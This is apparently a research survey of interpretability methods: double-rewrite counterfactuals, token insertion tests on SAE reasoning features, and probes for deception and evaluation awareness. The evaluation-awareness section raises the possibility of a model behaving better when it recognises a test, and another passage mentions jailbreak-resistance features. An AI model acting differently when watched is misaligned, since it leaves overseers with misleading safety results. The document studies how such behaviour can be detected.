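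To test this, the researchers measured the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should have no effect on the reward. They added typing errors only to reviews that start with a vowel. One review, which began "It wsa great to see smoe", had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the reward was still −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with the first rewrite, is therefore −2.0, while the double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is 0. Over the whole collection, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers misspelled more words, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

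A second test measured whether a review's length affects a sentiment classifier, using sets of reviews in which a growing share of the long ones were positive. Simply comparing long reviews with short ones suggested a strong effect that grew with this share. The single-rewrite estimate started near zero but became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed constant near zero.

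The true effect was about zero in both tests, so they show that double rewriting avoids producing false effects, but they are weaker evidence that it measures real effects accurately. In a third test, the estimated effect of helpfulness stayed nearly constant as the researchers varied how often helpful answers were also complex, but the true effect was unknown.

For several leading reward models, simply comparing answers with and without a property gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known bias toward long answers may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so the method is cheap enough to use on a learned direction.

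### When the side effects do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average under two conditions. The side effects must follow the same distribution whether the rewrite adds or removes the property, and they must contribute to the score separately from everything else:

s = g(property, unchanged features) + h(side effects)

The average of h is then the same for x₀ and x₀₁, so it cancels out of the difference. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers present the theorem only as proof that the method can work.

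The first condition fails when something else changes along with the property. In one example, a chatbot's answer listed potatoes, tomatoes and other vegetables as popular choices. GPT-4o rewrote the answer to make the sentiment negative, calling them "unpopular choices", and the next rewrite called them "unique and exciting options". The reward fell from 0.109 to 0.090, then rose to 0.107. The negative version changed both the tone and a factual claim, so we cannot tell from the double rewrite which change lowered the reward.

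A direction found from deceptive and honest stories has the same problem. Suppose deception adds 0.2 to the score and a guilty tone adds 0.5. If the language model removes the guilt along with the deception and later restores both, the double rewrite gives 0.7 as the effect of deception. Similarly, a language model that puts an apology back into a story will probably use "sorry" again, so even a direction that detects only that word would appear to detect apologies. Forbidding marker words such as "sorry" in the second rewrite would help to distinguish a direction that detects apologies from one that detects the word.

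Removing a property may also be harder than adding one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate direct rewrites from 1 to 10, and the average was 9.38 for adding a property and 7.97 for removing one. A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave averages of 9.44 and 8.43. With the study's own procedure, which uses evidence to guide the rewriting, GPT-5-mini's averages were 9.60 and 9.32. The lower ratings for removal don't show that the side effects differ, because a rewrite can also get a low rating for leaving some of the property in place. But they are a reason to check additions and removals separately.

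SAE features can violate the second condition because they can't go below zero. Suppose a feature's value is 0.4 with the concept and 0.1 without it, and a more polished style lowers its input by 0.3. After rewriting, the values are 0.1 and 0. The double rewrite then gives an effect of 0.1 instead of 0.3, even though both texts are equally polished.

Rewriting can also change what the text says. One chatbot answer in Reber and colleagues' data apologised for not understanding the term "task rabbit" and asked what it meant. When asked to make this answer more positive, GPT-4o instead explained that Task Rabbit is a service for finding people to do tasks. The second rewrite kept the explanation, so the comparison measured the effect of sentiment on an explanation rather than on a request for clarification. This makes no difference if sentiment and content contribute additively to the score,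 but if the effect of sentiment depends on the content, the estimate may not hold for the original answer.

Some properties make no sense for some texts. When GPT-4o had to rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes in a negative tone, it asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues avoided data sets with many such cases.

### Checking generated counterfactuals

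In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to study five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. People also compared 100 of the rewritten pairs for each feature, and the models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4 percent of cases. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

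Human judgements are useful because people also see a rewrite's side effects. If rewriting had improved the flattering answers in some other way, people should also have preferred them more often. But the pairs were not always close matches. In the published example for jargon, the plain answer has 9 words, while the version with jargon has 15 and adds claims about how exercise works. For a learned direction, people could rate how strongly each rewrite expresses the concept, as well as its tone and other likely side effects.

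Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested counterfactuals against a known answer in *LIBERTy*. They had GPT-4o write job applicants' personal statements, medical posts and interviews with nurses, each from a list of facts, a persona and a template. To produce the reference counterfactual, they changed one fact, updated any facts that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. The correct effect of changing the fact is the difference between a model's outputs for the two texts.

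They then estimated these effects by asking a language model to edit the original text. The average error was 0.55, and the estimates put two effects in the right order 49 percent of the time. Comparing each text with a similar existing text that already had the changed fact worked better, with an average error of 0.34 and the right order 74 percent of the time. Earlier work on short restaurant reviews had found the reverse, but in that work people had made the reference counterfactuals by editing the reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit, which differs from producing the text that would have been written if the fact had been different.

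The result partly depends on what the benchmark counts as correct. The existing texts came from the same process as the reference counterfactuals, which gives the matching method an advantage it may not have on ordinary writing. The study also measured effects on models' answers, not on learned directions. Still, it shows that a fluent edit can give a poor estimate, and that researchers must decide whether changing one detail should also change its consequences. If a character no longer intends to deceive anyone, a minimal edit may leave the character nervous for no reason, while a new story would probably omit the nervousness.

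Other recent work builds contrasting texts for probes. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), one language model wrote all the training examples from one prompt, in pairs with matching sentence structure. As with double rewriting, traces of the model's style therefore appear on both sides. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence for human-like misalignment in AI, kept the false statements but removed the intention to deceive, for example by having a model translate a deceptive line or give wrong answers as an open joke. Deception probes often still classified these texts as deceptive. Researchers also use language models to write counterexamples to a proposed explanation of an SAE feature, as in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026).

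A language model instructed to change a property of a text may not succeed. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), a model had to alter a maths problem so that the answer became 25, but when it solved the new problem, it answered 26. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) prompts a language model to change one piece of information, keep everything else the same and then judge whether the edited text is coherent. A different model or a person should also check whether the intended change took place.

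This check must not use the score of the direction under study. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) found that counterfactuals from language models read naturally but often failed to change a classifier's output. That is a failure when the aim is to find a text that changes the output, but it is a valid result when testing whether the output depends on a property. Discarding the rewrites that don't lower a direction's score would make any direction appear to detect the property.

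### What the word adds, or what the detector reads

Harbecke and Alt interpret their attributions as the value of the information that a word adds. On this interpretation, a near-zero attribution for a predictable word is correct. If the rest of the text makes "sorry" 90 percent certain, a reader learns little from seeing it. But the detector's whole score may still depend on that word, and someone could evade the detector by writing "my apologies" instead. "Sorry" can therefore correctly have an attribution of 0.1 for the information it adds and 1 for its effect on the detector's score.

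| What replaces "sorry" | What the fall in score measures |
|---|---|
| All likely words, including "sorry" | What "sorry" adds to what the context already implies |
| Likely words other than "sorry" | How much the score depends on having "sorry" and not another word that fits |
| A synonym | How much the score depends on the wording when the meaning stays the same |
| A rewrite without the apology, compared with a second rewrite that restores it | The effect of the apology and everything that comes and goes with it |

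Averaging over all likely words is the wrong default for most work on learned directions, which aims to find out what the detector responds to. The average is suited to tasks such as choosing which words a person should check in a long document, where a word that anyone could have guessed is less informative. Even then, the average depends on how easily BERT can guess each word. The language model that contains the direction may predict different words, and a score computed from left to right at "sorry" cannot use the later words that helped BERT guess it.

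## Inserting words where the concept is absent

The opposite of masking is to add words to a text that lacks the concept and check whether the score rises. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026), George Ma and three colleagues tried this on SAE features that seemed to detect reasoning. Most of these features became more active when the researchers added a few tokens to ordinary text.

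### Necessity and sufficiency

If masking a cue lowers a text's score, the cue was necessary for that score. Inserting the cue into a text without the concept tests whether it is sufficient to raise the score by itself. Either result may hold only for the texts in the experiment. For example, "sorry" can be necessary in a text with no other sign of an apology but unnecessary in one that also contains "my fault".

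Language models often write "wait" when they backtrack, meaning that they notice a mistake and change course. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two sentences that separate the word from the concept. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the word "wait", and "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but doesn't express backtracking. The table shows how four invented detectors would score texts of each kind.

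| Detector | "Wait" and backtracking | "Wait" only | Backtracking only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word detector | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept detector | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both must be present | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Inserting "wait" into a text that contains neither the word nor backtracking raises the scores of the word detector and the detector that responds to either one. Paraphrasing a backtracking text to remove "wait" lowers the scores of the word detector and the detector that needs both. Together, the two tests distinguish all four detectors.

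Masking is harder to interpret because the masked text could belong in either of two columns. It belongs under "backtracking only" if a reader can still tell that the writer changed course, and under "neither" if masking "wait" also hid the change of course, in which case all four scores fall.

A concept detector's score should stay the same when the cue is removed but the concept remains, and it should not rise when the cue is added where the concept is absent. A detector that passes both tests may still be detecting something else that accompanies the concept. If every backtracking text mentions an obstacle, a detector of obstacles gets the same scores as a detector of backtracking. To tell them apart, the researcher also needs texts in which someone meets an obstacle but continues as planned, and texts in which someone changes course without meeting one.

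### How the study chose its features

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Several groups had looked for SAE features behind this behaviour. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) searched for features that are active around words associated with human reasoning. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein extracted features from two models as they solved maths problems with and without a chain of thought.

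Ma and colleagues chose their candidates by contrast. They took 1,000 excerpts from chains of thought, about either hard maths problems or general questions, and 1,000 excerpts from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. Excerpts had at most 64 tokens, which leaves little room for trying one approach and returning to another. A feature's score on an excerpt was its highest activation at any token. The researchers then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which measures the distance between two averages relative to the spread within the groups:

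d = (average on reasoning text − average on ordinary text) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation. For two groups of equal size, it is √((s₁² + s₂²)/2), where s₁ and s₂ are the groups' standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.56, a d of 0.5 to 0.64, and a d of 0.8 to 0.71.

The researchers kept the top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and reasoning data. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the 14 main configurations, so many candidates were poor detectors of reasoning even before the researchers inserted any tokens. When they ranked one model's features by AUROC instead, the top 100 averaged only 0.67.

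The candidate features also depended heavily on the subject. In the two Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for maths were also in the top 100 for general questions. A feature that detects reasoning in any subject should appear in both lists, so the small overlap is evidence against general reasoning features that doesn't rely on inserting words.

### Inserting the top tokens

Ma and colleagues chose which tokens to insert by averaging a feature's activation over every occurrence of each token in the reasoning text, then ranking the tokens by this average. They did the same for pairs and triples of adjacent tokens.

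They then added the top tokens to 500 excerpts of ordinary text in eight ways. In some, they put three tokens at the start, spread them through the text or replaced random words with them. In others, they inserted two pairs or one triple at random places, or added tokens together with the context that usually precedes them. For each method, they calculated d between the altered and unaltered excerpts, and they classified the feature by the largest of the eight values.

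A feature is called "token-driven" if its d is at least 0.8, "partially token-driven" from 0.5 and "weakly token-driven" from 0.2. It is called "context-dependent" if its d is below 0.2 or the difference is not statistically significant. The table gives the number of features in each class for six of the configurations.

| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
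|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | Maths | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Maths | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Maths | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | Maths | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | General | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

The study's headline result is that 45 to 90 percent of candidates across 22 configurations respond to a few inserted tokens, but that range comes from only the 14 main configurations. It counts all three token-driven classes. Including the other eight configurations, which use different models or ways of ranking features, widens the range to 43 to 96 percent. Of the 1,400 candidates in the main configurations, 44 percent were token-driven, 12 percent partially token-driven, 18 percent weakly token-driven, and 26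 percent context-dependent.

In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) applied the same procedure to 100 features of the DeepSeek model and used the resulting classes to test their own measure.

### How much a small d means

A d of 0.2 is a low bar for a feature that is usually silent. Suppose that a feature is never active in the unaltered excerpts, and that after insertion it reaches some fixed level in a share p of them. The level cancels out of the calculation, leaving:

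d = √(2p / (1 − p))

The feature then counts as weakly token-driven if it becomes active in 2 percent of the altered excerpts, partially token-driven at 11 percent, and token-driven at 24 percent. This holds even if its activation is far lower than on real reasoning text. Requiring a d of at least 0.5 lowers the range in the main configurations from 45–90 percent to 29–75 percent, and in the Gemma 2 models to 8–20 percent. The result remains substantial in the newer Gemma models, but the effects counted as responses to inserted tokens vary widely in size.

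Classifying each feature by the best of eight methods also makes a response easier to find, mainly because a feature needs to respond to only one kind of edit. Chance contributes little, since with 500 excerpts on each side, it alone would take the best of eight values above 0.2 less than 1 percent of the time. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, putting tokens at the start of the text worked best for 69.7 percent of the features, so part of the effect may depend on the unusual opening.

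The maximum over tokens also favours brief spikes, because a single active token can raise it. Using it here is consistent with how the researchers selected the features, but someone who scores whole texts by the mean over tokens would probably see much smaller effects.

The researchers also compared the features' average activation. For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, it was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, and they describe the last two as parity. But the averages depend heavily on a few very active features. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so for a typical feature, insertion closed only about a third of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text.

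### Odd text and accidental reasoning

Like masking, insertion produces strange text, which can activate features unrelated to the change. Ma and colleagues compare altered excerpts with unaltered ones but do not report a control that inserts random tokens. A stricter control would insert one candidate feature's top tokens and measure another's activation, so that each set of tokens would test one feature and serve as a control for the rest.

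Two results suggest that strangeness isn't the whole explanation. The same procedure classified only 1 to 8 percent of the Gemma 2 candidates as strongly token-driven, so inserted tokens don't automatically activate features. Lin and colleagues also compared the classes without inserting anything, by measuring how strongly a small change to each preceding token would affect a feature and how widely this influence was spread. At layer 19 of the DeepSeek model, the average spread was equivalent to equal influence from about 21 tokens for token-driven features and 26 for context-dependent ones. A randomly chosen context-dependent feature had a wider spread than a randomly chosen token-driven one 73 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the layer and SAE. The classes therefore differ modestly on normal text too.

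Inserting a word can also add some of the concept to the text. Adding "therefore" between "The shop was closed" and "He went home" turns two events into a reason and its consequence. If a feature becomes active, it may have responded to this new relation rather than to the word. To test a word alone, the researcher has to use it in an ordinary sentence where it has another meaning, such as "Please wait by the entrance", where "by" means "near".

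The procedure can also miss features that depend on words. It inserted at most three adjacent tokens, so it could misclassify a feature that needs a longer phrase as context-dependent. The study found examples of this in its second stage.

### Texts written to mislead the remaining features

Ma and colleagues next tested context-dependent features with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. For each feature, they gave Gemini the top tokens, several strongly activating excerpts and the activation at every token. Gemini proposed an explanation of what the feature detects, then wrote two kinds of text to test it:

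- Non-reasoning texts that fit the explanation. A text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature more than half as much as the most activating reasoning excerpt did.
- Paraphrases of the reasoning excerpts that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if its activation was below 5 percent of the same maximum.

Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round. The search ended once Gemini had found three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature.

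It judged 248 features from the main configurations this way and called none of them genuine, with high confidence in 236 cases. It also rejected all 126 features from the other configurations. The search took no more than two rounds for three quarters of the 153 features whose search length the study reports.

The table shows examples from Gemma-3-4B at layer 22. Each text is the opening or part of a longer one.

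| Feature | Gemini's explanation | Non-reasoning text that activates it | Paraphrase that silences it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4010 | The phrase "First, I need to" | "First, I need to wipe the table" | "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally" |
| 163 | A purpose followed by necessary steps | "tourists first need to traverse the dense jungle path" | "Initial thoughts focused on why AI finds humor difficult" |
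| 444 | Abstract nouns such as "process" and "topic" | "The editor circled the sentence in red" | "I have to take 27 away from 100" |

Feature 4010 was about equally active whether the phrase introduced a maths problem or a dirty table. It had passed the insertion test only because its phrase is longer than three tokens. So if inserting a few tokens doesn't activate a feature, that is weak evidence that the feature detects meaning.

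Some of the false positives are less clear-cut. In one, a person assembling a bookshelf needs to work out which board goes at the bottom and plans to look for holes near its edge. That is practical reasoning, although the study counts the text as containing no reasoning. Wang and colleagues include planning among the five kinds of reasoning they study, so by their definition a feature that responds to such texts may be correctly detecting reasoning.

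The search also shows only that counterexamples exist. With up to 50 attempts of each kind and feedback after every round, it could probably find mistakes in any imperfect detector. The candidates were imperfect from the start, so many genuine reasoning excerpts must have had low activations too. The share of first-round texts that succeed would better measure how often a feature fails. Running the search on a feature known to follow meaning would show whether such a feature can pass.

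Lin and colleagues made the paraphrase test more informative by adding two comparisons. One was an unrelated text, which gives the feature's background activation. The other had the original tokens in a random order, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys most of the meaning. They measured the share of activation that survives a paraphrase:

retention = (paraphrase − unrelated text) / (original − unrelated text)

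They then subtracted the retention of the shuffled text. A positive result means changing the words reduced the activation less than shuffling them did. The median result rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent one. So although Gemini rejected every context-dependent feature it examined, these features as a group follow meaning more closely than the others.

### Why sparsity might favour cues

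Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why SAEs might find cues more easily than reasoning. Their model splits an activation on reasoning text into two parts. One is a cue of constant size a along a fixed direction. The other, which represents the many ways to express the same reasoning, varies at random over k − 1 further directions and has a total size of about b. The SAE has to describe the activation with a few numbers, with a penalty, λ, on their size.

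The best code under this penalty shrinks every number by λ/2 and sets the smaller ones to zero. The cue is one large number, so most of it can survive. The variation consists of many small numbers, and the more directions it occupies, the smaller each one is. The theorem limits the expected energy, or squared length, that the code keeps from the variation:

energy kept ≤ b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

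Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.5, and the variation covers 100 directions. The code stores the cue as 0.75. The numbers for the variation have a typical size of 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.25, and the code keeps at most 1.4 percent of their energy. A similar result holds for SAEs that keep only the K largest values.

The proof assumes that the directions are perpendicular, that the SAE already has a feature for each, and that the variation follows the same bell curve in all directions. It doesn't describe how an SAE learns. The researchers present the proof as motivation for their experiments.

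A more important assumption concerns what reasoning texts have in common. The variation averages to zero, so the cue contains everything these texts share, but the mathematics doesn't require the cue to be a word. If a language model had one direction for backtracking in any wording, the theorem would predict that an SAE keeps it. A difference in means would also find that direction, because under the theorem's assumptions, subtracting the average of ordinary text leaves only the cue. The theorem explains why stable properties survive better than variable ones, but only experiments can show whether those stable properties are words.

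### What steering can and cannot answer

The case for reasoning features relies largely on steering. Galichin and colleagues report that amplifying their features improved results on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2 percent and made the chains of thought 20.5 percent longer. They also found evidence that the features exist only in models with reasoning abilities. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selected features that make keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, then ranked them by how well they controlled the model. Steering with them could redirect models from wrong lines of reasoning to correct ones, which raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

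These results concern the effects of amplifying a feature. Inserting words tests what activates it, and an SAE uses separate vectors for detecting a feature and for amplifying it. Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature that detects "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often. The model might then check its work more because it learned in training to do so after that word. Such a feature could also be specific to reasoning models if only they use the word this way.

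Lin and colleagues illustrate how steering a feature can reveal little about what it detects. On 500 maths problems, the DeepSeek model was right 86.5 percent of the time without steering and 90.4 percent when steered with a feature chosen by Galichin and colleagues' method. Amplifying a random fifth of all its features gave 90.1 percent. The interventions differ in size, but a gain in accuracy doesn't require features that detect reasoning.

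The other example concerns 25 features that earlier researchers had selected for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get a model to comply. Twenty-one of the features were active almost only at the first position of an undisguised request. Steering with those 21 raised the rate of successful defence against one type of jailbreak from 51 to 91 percent. With the other four, which did respond to content, the rate was 50 percent.

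Ma and colleagues ran their own small steering experiment with three features. None improved accuracy on 30 competition maths problems or on a set of graduate-level science questions. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but one feature lowered accuracy on the science questions from 37.9 to 13.6 percent. The experiment tested too few features, at only one steering strength, to refute the earlier gains.

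There seems to be no published reply to the study from Galichin and colleagues or from the other groups that had identified reasoning features.

### Keeping the meaning and the cue apart

Wang and colleagues tried to build SAEs that depend less on individual words. Normally, an SAE encodes the activation at each token. One of their SAEs, Mean-Chunk, instead averages the activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and encodes the average. They trained it on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and compared it with two token-level SAEs.

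A language model wrote passages containing five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking and planning. The researchers used some of the passages to choose one feature per SAE for each kind of reasoning, with a cutoff that gave false alarms on at most 5 percent of ordinary documents. After making these choices, they had the remaining passages rewritten in two ways. Cue-free versions kept the reasoning but avoided the usual words, while cue-only versions used some of those words to describe events without that kind of reasoning.

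Mean-Chunk detected backtracking in 66 percent of the cue-free passages, while both token-level SAEs detected it in fewer than 5 percent. Mean-Chunk also produces sparse codes, so sparsity alone doesn't prevent a feature from detecting backtracking without its usual words.

The researchers averaged two rates across all five kinds of reasoning: the share of cue-free passages that an SAE's feature detected and the share of cue-only passages that it rejected. A feature that always or never responds would score 50 percent. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6 and 25.9 percent. At 25.9 percent, the second SAE's features responded to cue-only passages 48 percentage points more often than to cue-free ones, which is strong evidence that they respond to the cue words.

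The comparison favours the new SAEs. The cue-only passages had to include words that strongly activated the token-level features, and the cue-free passages had to avoid those words, but no words were chosen in the same way for Mean-Chunk. A fairer test would search for the words that activate each SAE's features and use them to test that SAE.

### Features that respond to a word and its usual meaning

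A feature can respond to both the word "wait" and backtracking. Suppose its activation is 5 when both are present, 3 for "wait" alone, 2 for backtracking alone and 0 for neither. Inserting "wait" into text without backtracking, as in "Please wait by the entrance", raises the activation from 0 to 3. Paraphrasing a backtracking passage to remove "wait" lowers it from 5 to 2. Labeling the feature as a detector of only the word or only backtracking would leave out part of what it responds to.

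Ma and colleagues' procedure would probably classify this feature as token-driven at the first stage and never test it with paraphrases. Only context-dependent features reached the second stage, so 1,036 of the 1,400 main candidates did not. In a plain-language summary, Ma and colleagues conclude that shallow cues can explain most of the candidates. The insertion results support only the weaker claim that cues are enough to raise most candidates' activation. The researchers acknowledge in the paper that their results do not rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

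Under the study's definition, a mixed feature isn't a genuine reasoning feature, because a word can activate it without any reasoning. It may still be useful, depending on the text. If a model nearly always writes "wait" in its chain of thought to change course, a feature that responds to the word would cause few false alarms there, though it would cause many in a hotel's messages to its guests.

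Researchers can measure the response to meaning separately by keeping the word in both texts and changing its meaning, as in "Wait, that sum is wrong" and "Wait here for the bus". In the invented example, the difference is 5 − 3 = 2. The paraphrase shows whether the feature would still detect backtracking if the model stopped writing "wait". Reporting the activation for all four combinations of word and meaning would give a user more information than placing the feature in one class.

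## Evaluation-awareness probes: when the cue is not a word

Language models often recognise that a prompt comes from a test, which is usually called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, safety tests are misleading, so researchers have looked for directions that detect this recognition. Masking words is a poor way to check such a direction, because tests differ from ordinary requests in more than vocabulary. For example, a multiple-choice question has a layout that doesn't depend on any single word.

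Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean different things. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines it as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, meaning ordinary use. Many researchers test their probes on labels that record where each prompt came from. But a safety researcher mainly wants to know what the model took the prompt to be, and the labels can differ from that because a model can mistake a real request for a test, or the reverse.

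### Tests without the layout, and the layout without a test

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a standard evaluation-awareness probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The evaluation prompts came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are benchmarks of exam questions and school maths problems. The deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were typically about twice as long, so Devbunova selected 1,076 user messages of matching length. A logistic regression on the last token's activation separated the two groups almost perfectly.

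In these data, only the tests look like benchmark items. Devbunova therefore added two groups that reverse this pattern. The first contains user requests that DeepSeek-V3, a language model, rewrote as benchmark items, for instance with four lettered options. The second contains tests without a benchmark's layout, which are opening lines from MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about dialogues. The table shows the percentage of each group that two probes classified as evaluation at layer 24.

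| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark items | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from MuTual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark items | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe followed the format in both new groups at every layer reported. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone, without the layout, had almost no effect. So the probe was responding more to structure than to style.

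The 94.5 percent counts as an error only if the correct label depends on where the request came from. Four lettered options are good evidence of a test, and a person might take the rewritten requests for exam questions. The model may have represented them that way too, in which case the probe read that representation correctly. Still, the probe's near-perfect accuracy on the original data is no evidence that it detects anything beyond the format.

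### Why masking one word misses a layout

Suppose an invented prompt reads "Which gas do plants absorb? A) Oxygen B) Carbon dioxide C) Helium D) Neon", and a probe scores it 1 if at least two lettered options remain and 0 otherwise. Replacing "Helium" with "thing" leaves four lettered options, and hiding the letter C leaves three. As with other redundant cues, no single mask changes the score, and neither does hiding two letters. The score falls only when a mask hides at least three letters at once.

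The usual lists of marker words make this worse because they tend to leave out the punctuation, line breaks and single letters that make up the layout. Masking all the ordinary words in a multiple-choice question would leave a question mark and four labelled blanks, which may look even more like a test.

Attributing a model's answer to every token, including punctuation, can find cues that masking words misses. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked two Phi-3 models whether a text came from an evaluation or from deployment, then used integrated gradients to attribute each answer to the text's tokens. In the smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, the top 5 percent of tokens accounted for about 70 percent of the signal, and multiple-choice delimiters were prominent among them. In Phi-3 Medium, the share was about 45 percent, so hiding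 a few tokens would probably miss more of the signal in the larger model. These attributions explain the models' one-word answers, but a probe's score could depend on other tokens.

A more direct test keeps the words and changes the layout. For example, a multiple-choice question could be rewritten without lettered options as "Do plants absorb oxygen, carbon dioxide, helium or neon?" A lower score would then point to the layout. Devbunova's rewrites instead add a layout to user requests, but they also add words, such as the wrong options. The design does not include the reverse rewrite, from benchmark questions to casual requests, because the conversational tests came from another dataset.

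### What the retrained probe may have learned

The probe has probably learned to recognise text from MuTual. It classifies all the MuTual opening lines as evaluation and no opening messages from real users, although the opening line of an everyday dialogue gives little sign that it belongs to a test. Devbunova concludes instead that the probe learned the underlying concept once format no longer predicted the label. The figures of 7.2 and 100 percent fit both explanations, but the first is simpler. Devbunova describes the MuTual lines as only an approximation of a conversational test.

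The rewritten requests have a similar problem, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote all of them. A probe could get nearly the same results by learning which texts come from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual and which come from ShareGPT or DeepSeek-V3. It could also use length, since the MuTual lines were shorter and the length matching covered only the original two groups. The fifth of the data that Devbunova kept for testing came from the same sources as the rest. Training with MuTual and testing on a different conversational benchmark would show whether the probe learned more than which dataset each text came from.

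Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. We would expect this if the probes recognise particular kinds of dataset, but another possible explanation is that the model did not recognise these prompts as tests. The study tested only linear probes on one model, and Devbunova does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

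Researchers can avoid benchmark layouts by telling the model whether it is in a test. They add a description of a test to some prompts and a description of ordinary use to others, then take the difference in means between the two sets. But they still have to choose the descriptions. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six descriptions of each kind and paired them in all 36 ways, using the same task texts each time.

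Across ten models in four families, two directions computed from the same pair of descriptions on separate halves of the task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. Adding task texts cannot make directions from different pairs agree, because a single task text already gave almost the same direction as the full set, with a cosine of 0.9925. Using only the last token, instead of an average that includes the descriptions' own tokens, gave similar results, with cosines of 0.98 for the same pair and 0.35 for different pairs.

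Noël also divided up the variance of the directions. All 36 share 27.3 percent of it, while 39.9 percent depends on the description of the test and 31.5 percent on the description of deployment. If the directions have equal lengths, these shares translate into cosines:

- Pairs that have the same description of the test: 0.273 + 0.399 = 0.67
- Pairs that have the same description of deployment: 0.273 + 0.315 = 0.59
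- Pairs that have neither description in common: 0.27

The average of these, weighted by the number of combinations in each group, is 0.37, which matches the measured average. So if two researchers each write both descriptions independently, their directions should be about 74 degrees apart. By the same arithmetic, averaging all 36 directions would raise the shared part of the squared length from 27 percent to about 70 percent.

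The choice of descriptions also changed conclusions about models. Researchers have compared models by how far the AUROC is from 0.5 at the layer where that distance is largest. Noël computed this distance for four Qwen2.5 models. In the table, the test description stays the same (a trial in which an oversight team monitors the model), and only the deployment description changes.

| Description of deployment | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
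|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

With the agent description, larger models seem more aware of being tested, but with the private chat they seem less aware. Over all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

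For these four models, each slope is largely a stable result of its descriptions, although a correlation over so few models could easily be noise. When Noël recomputed the 36 slopes on separate halves of the test items, the two sets correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller samples. There were also both positive and negative correlations in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

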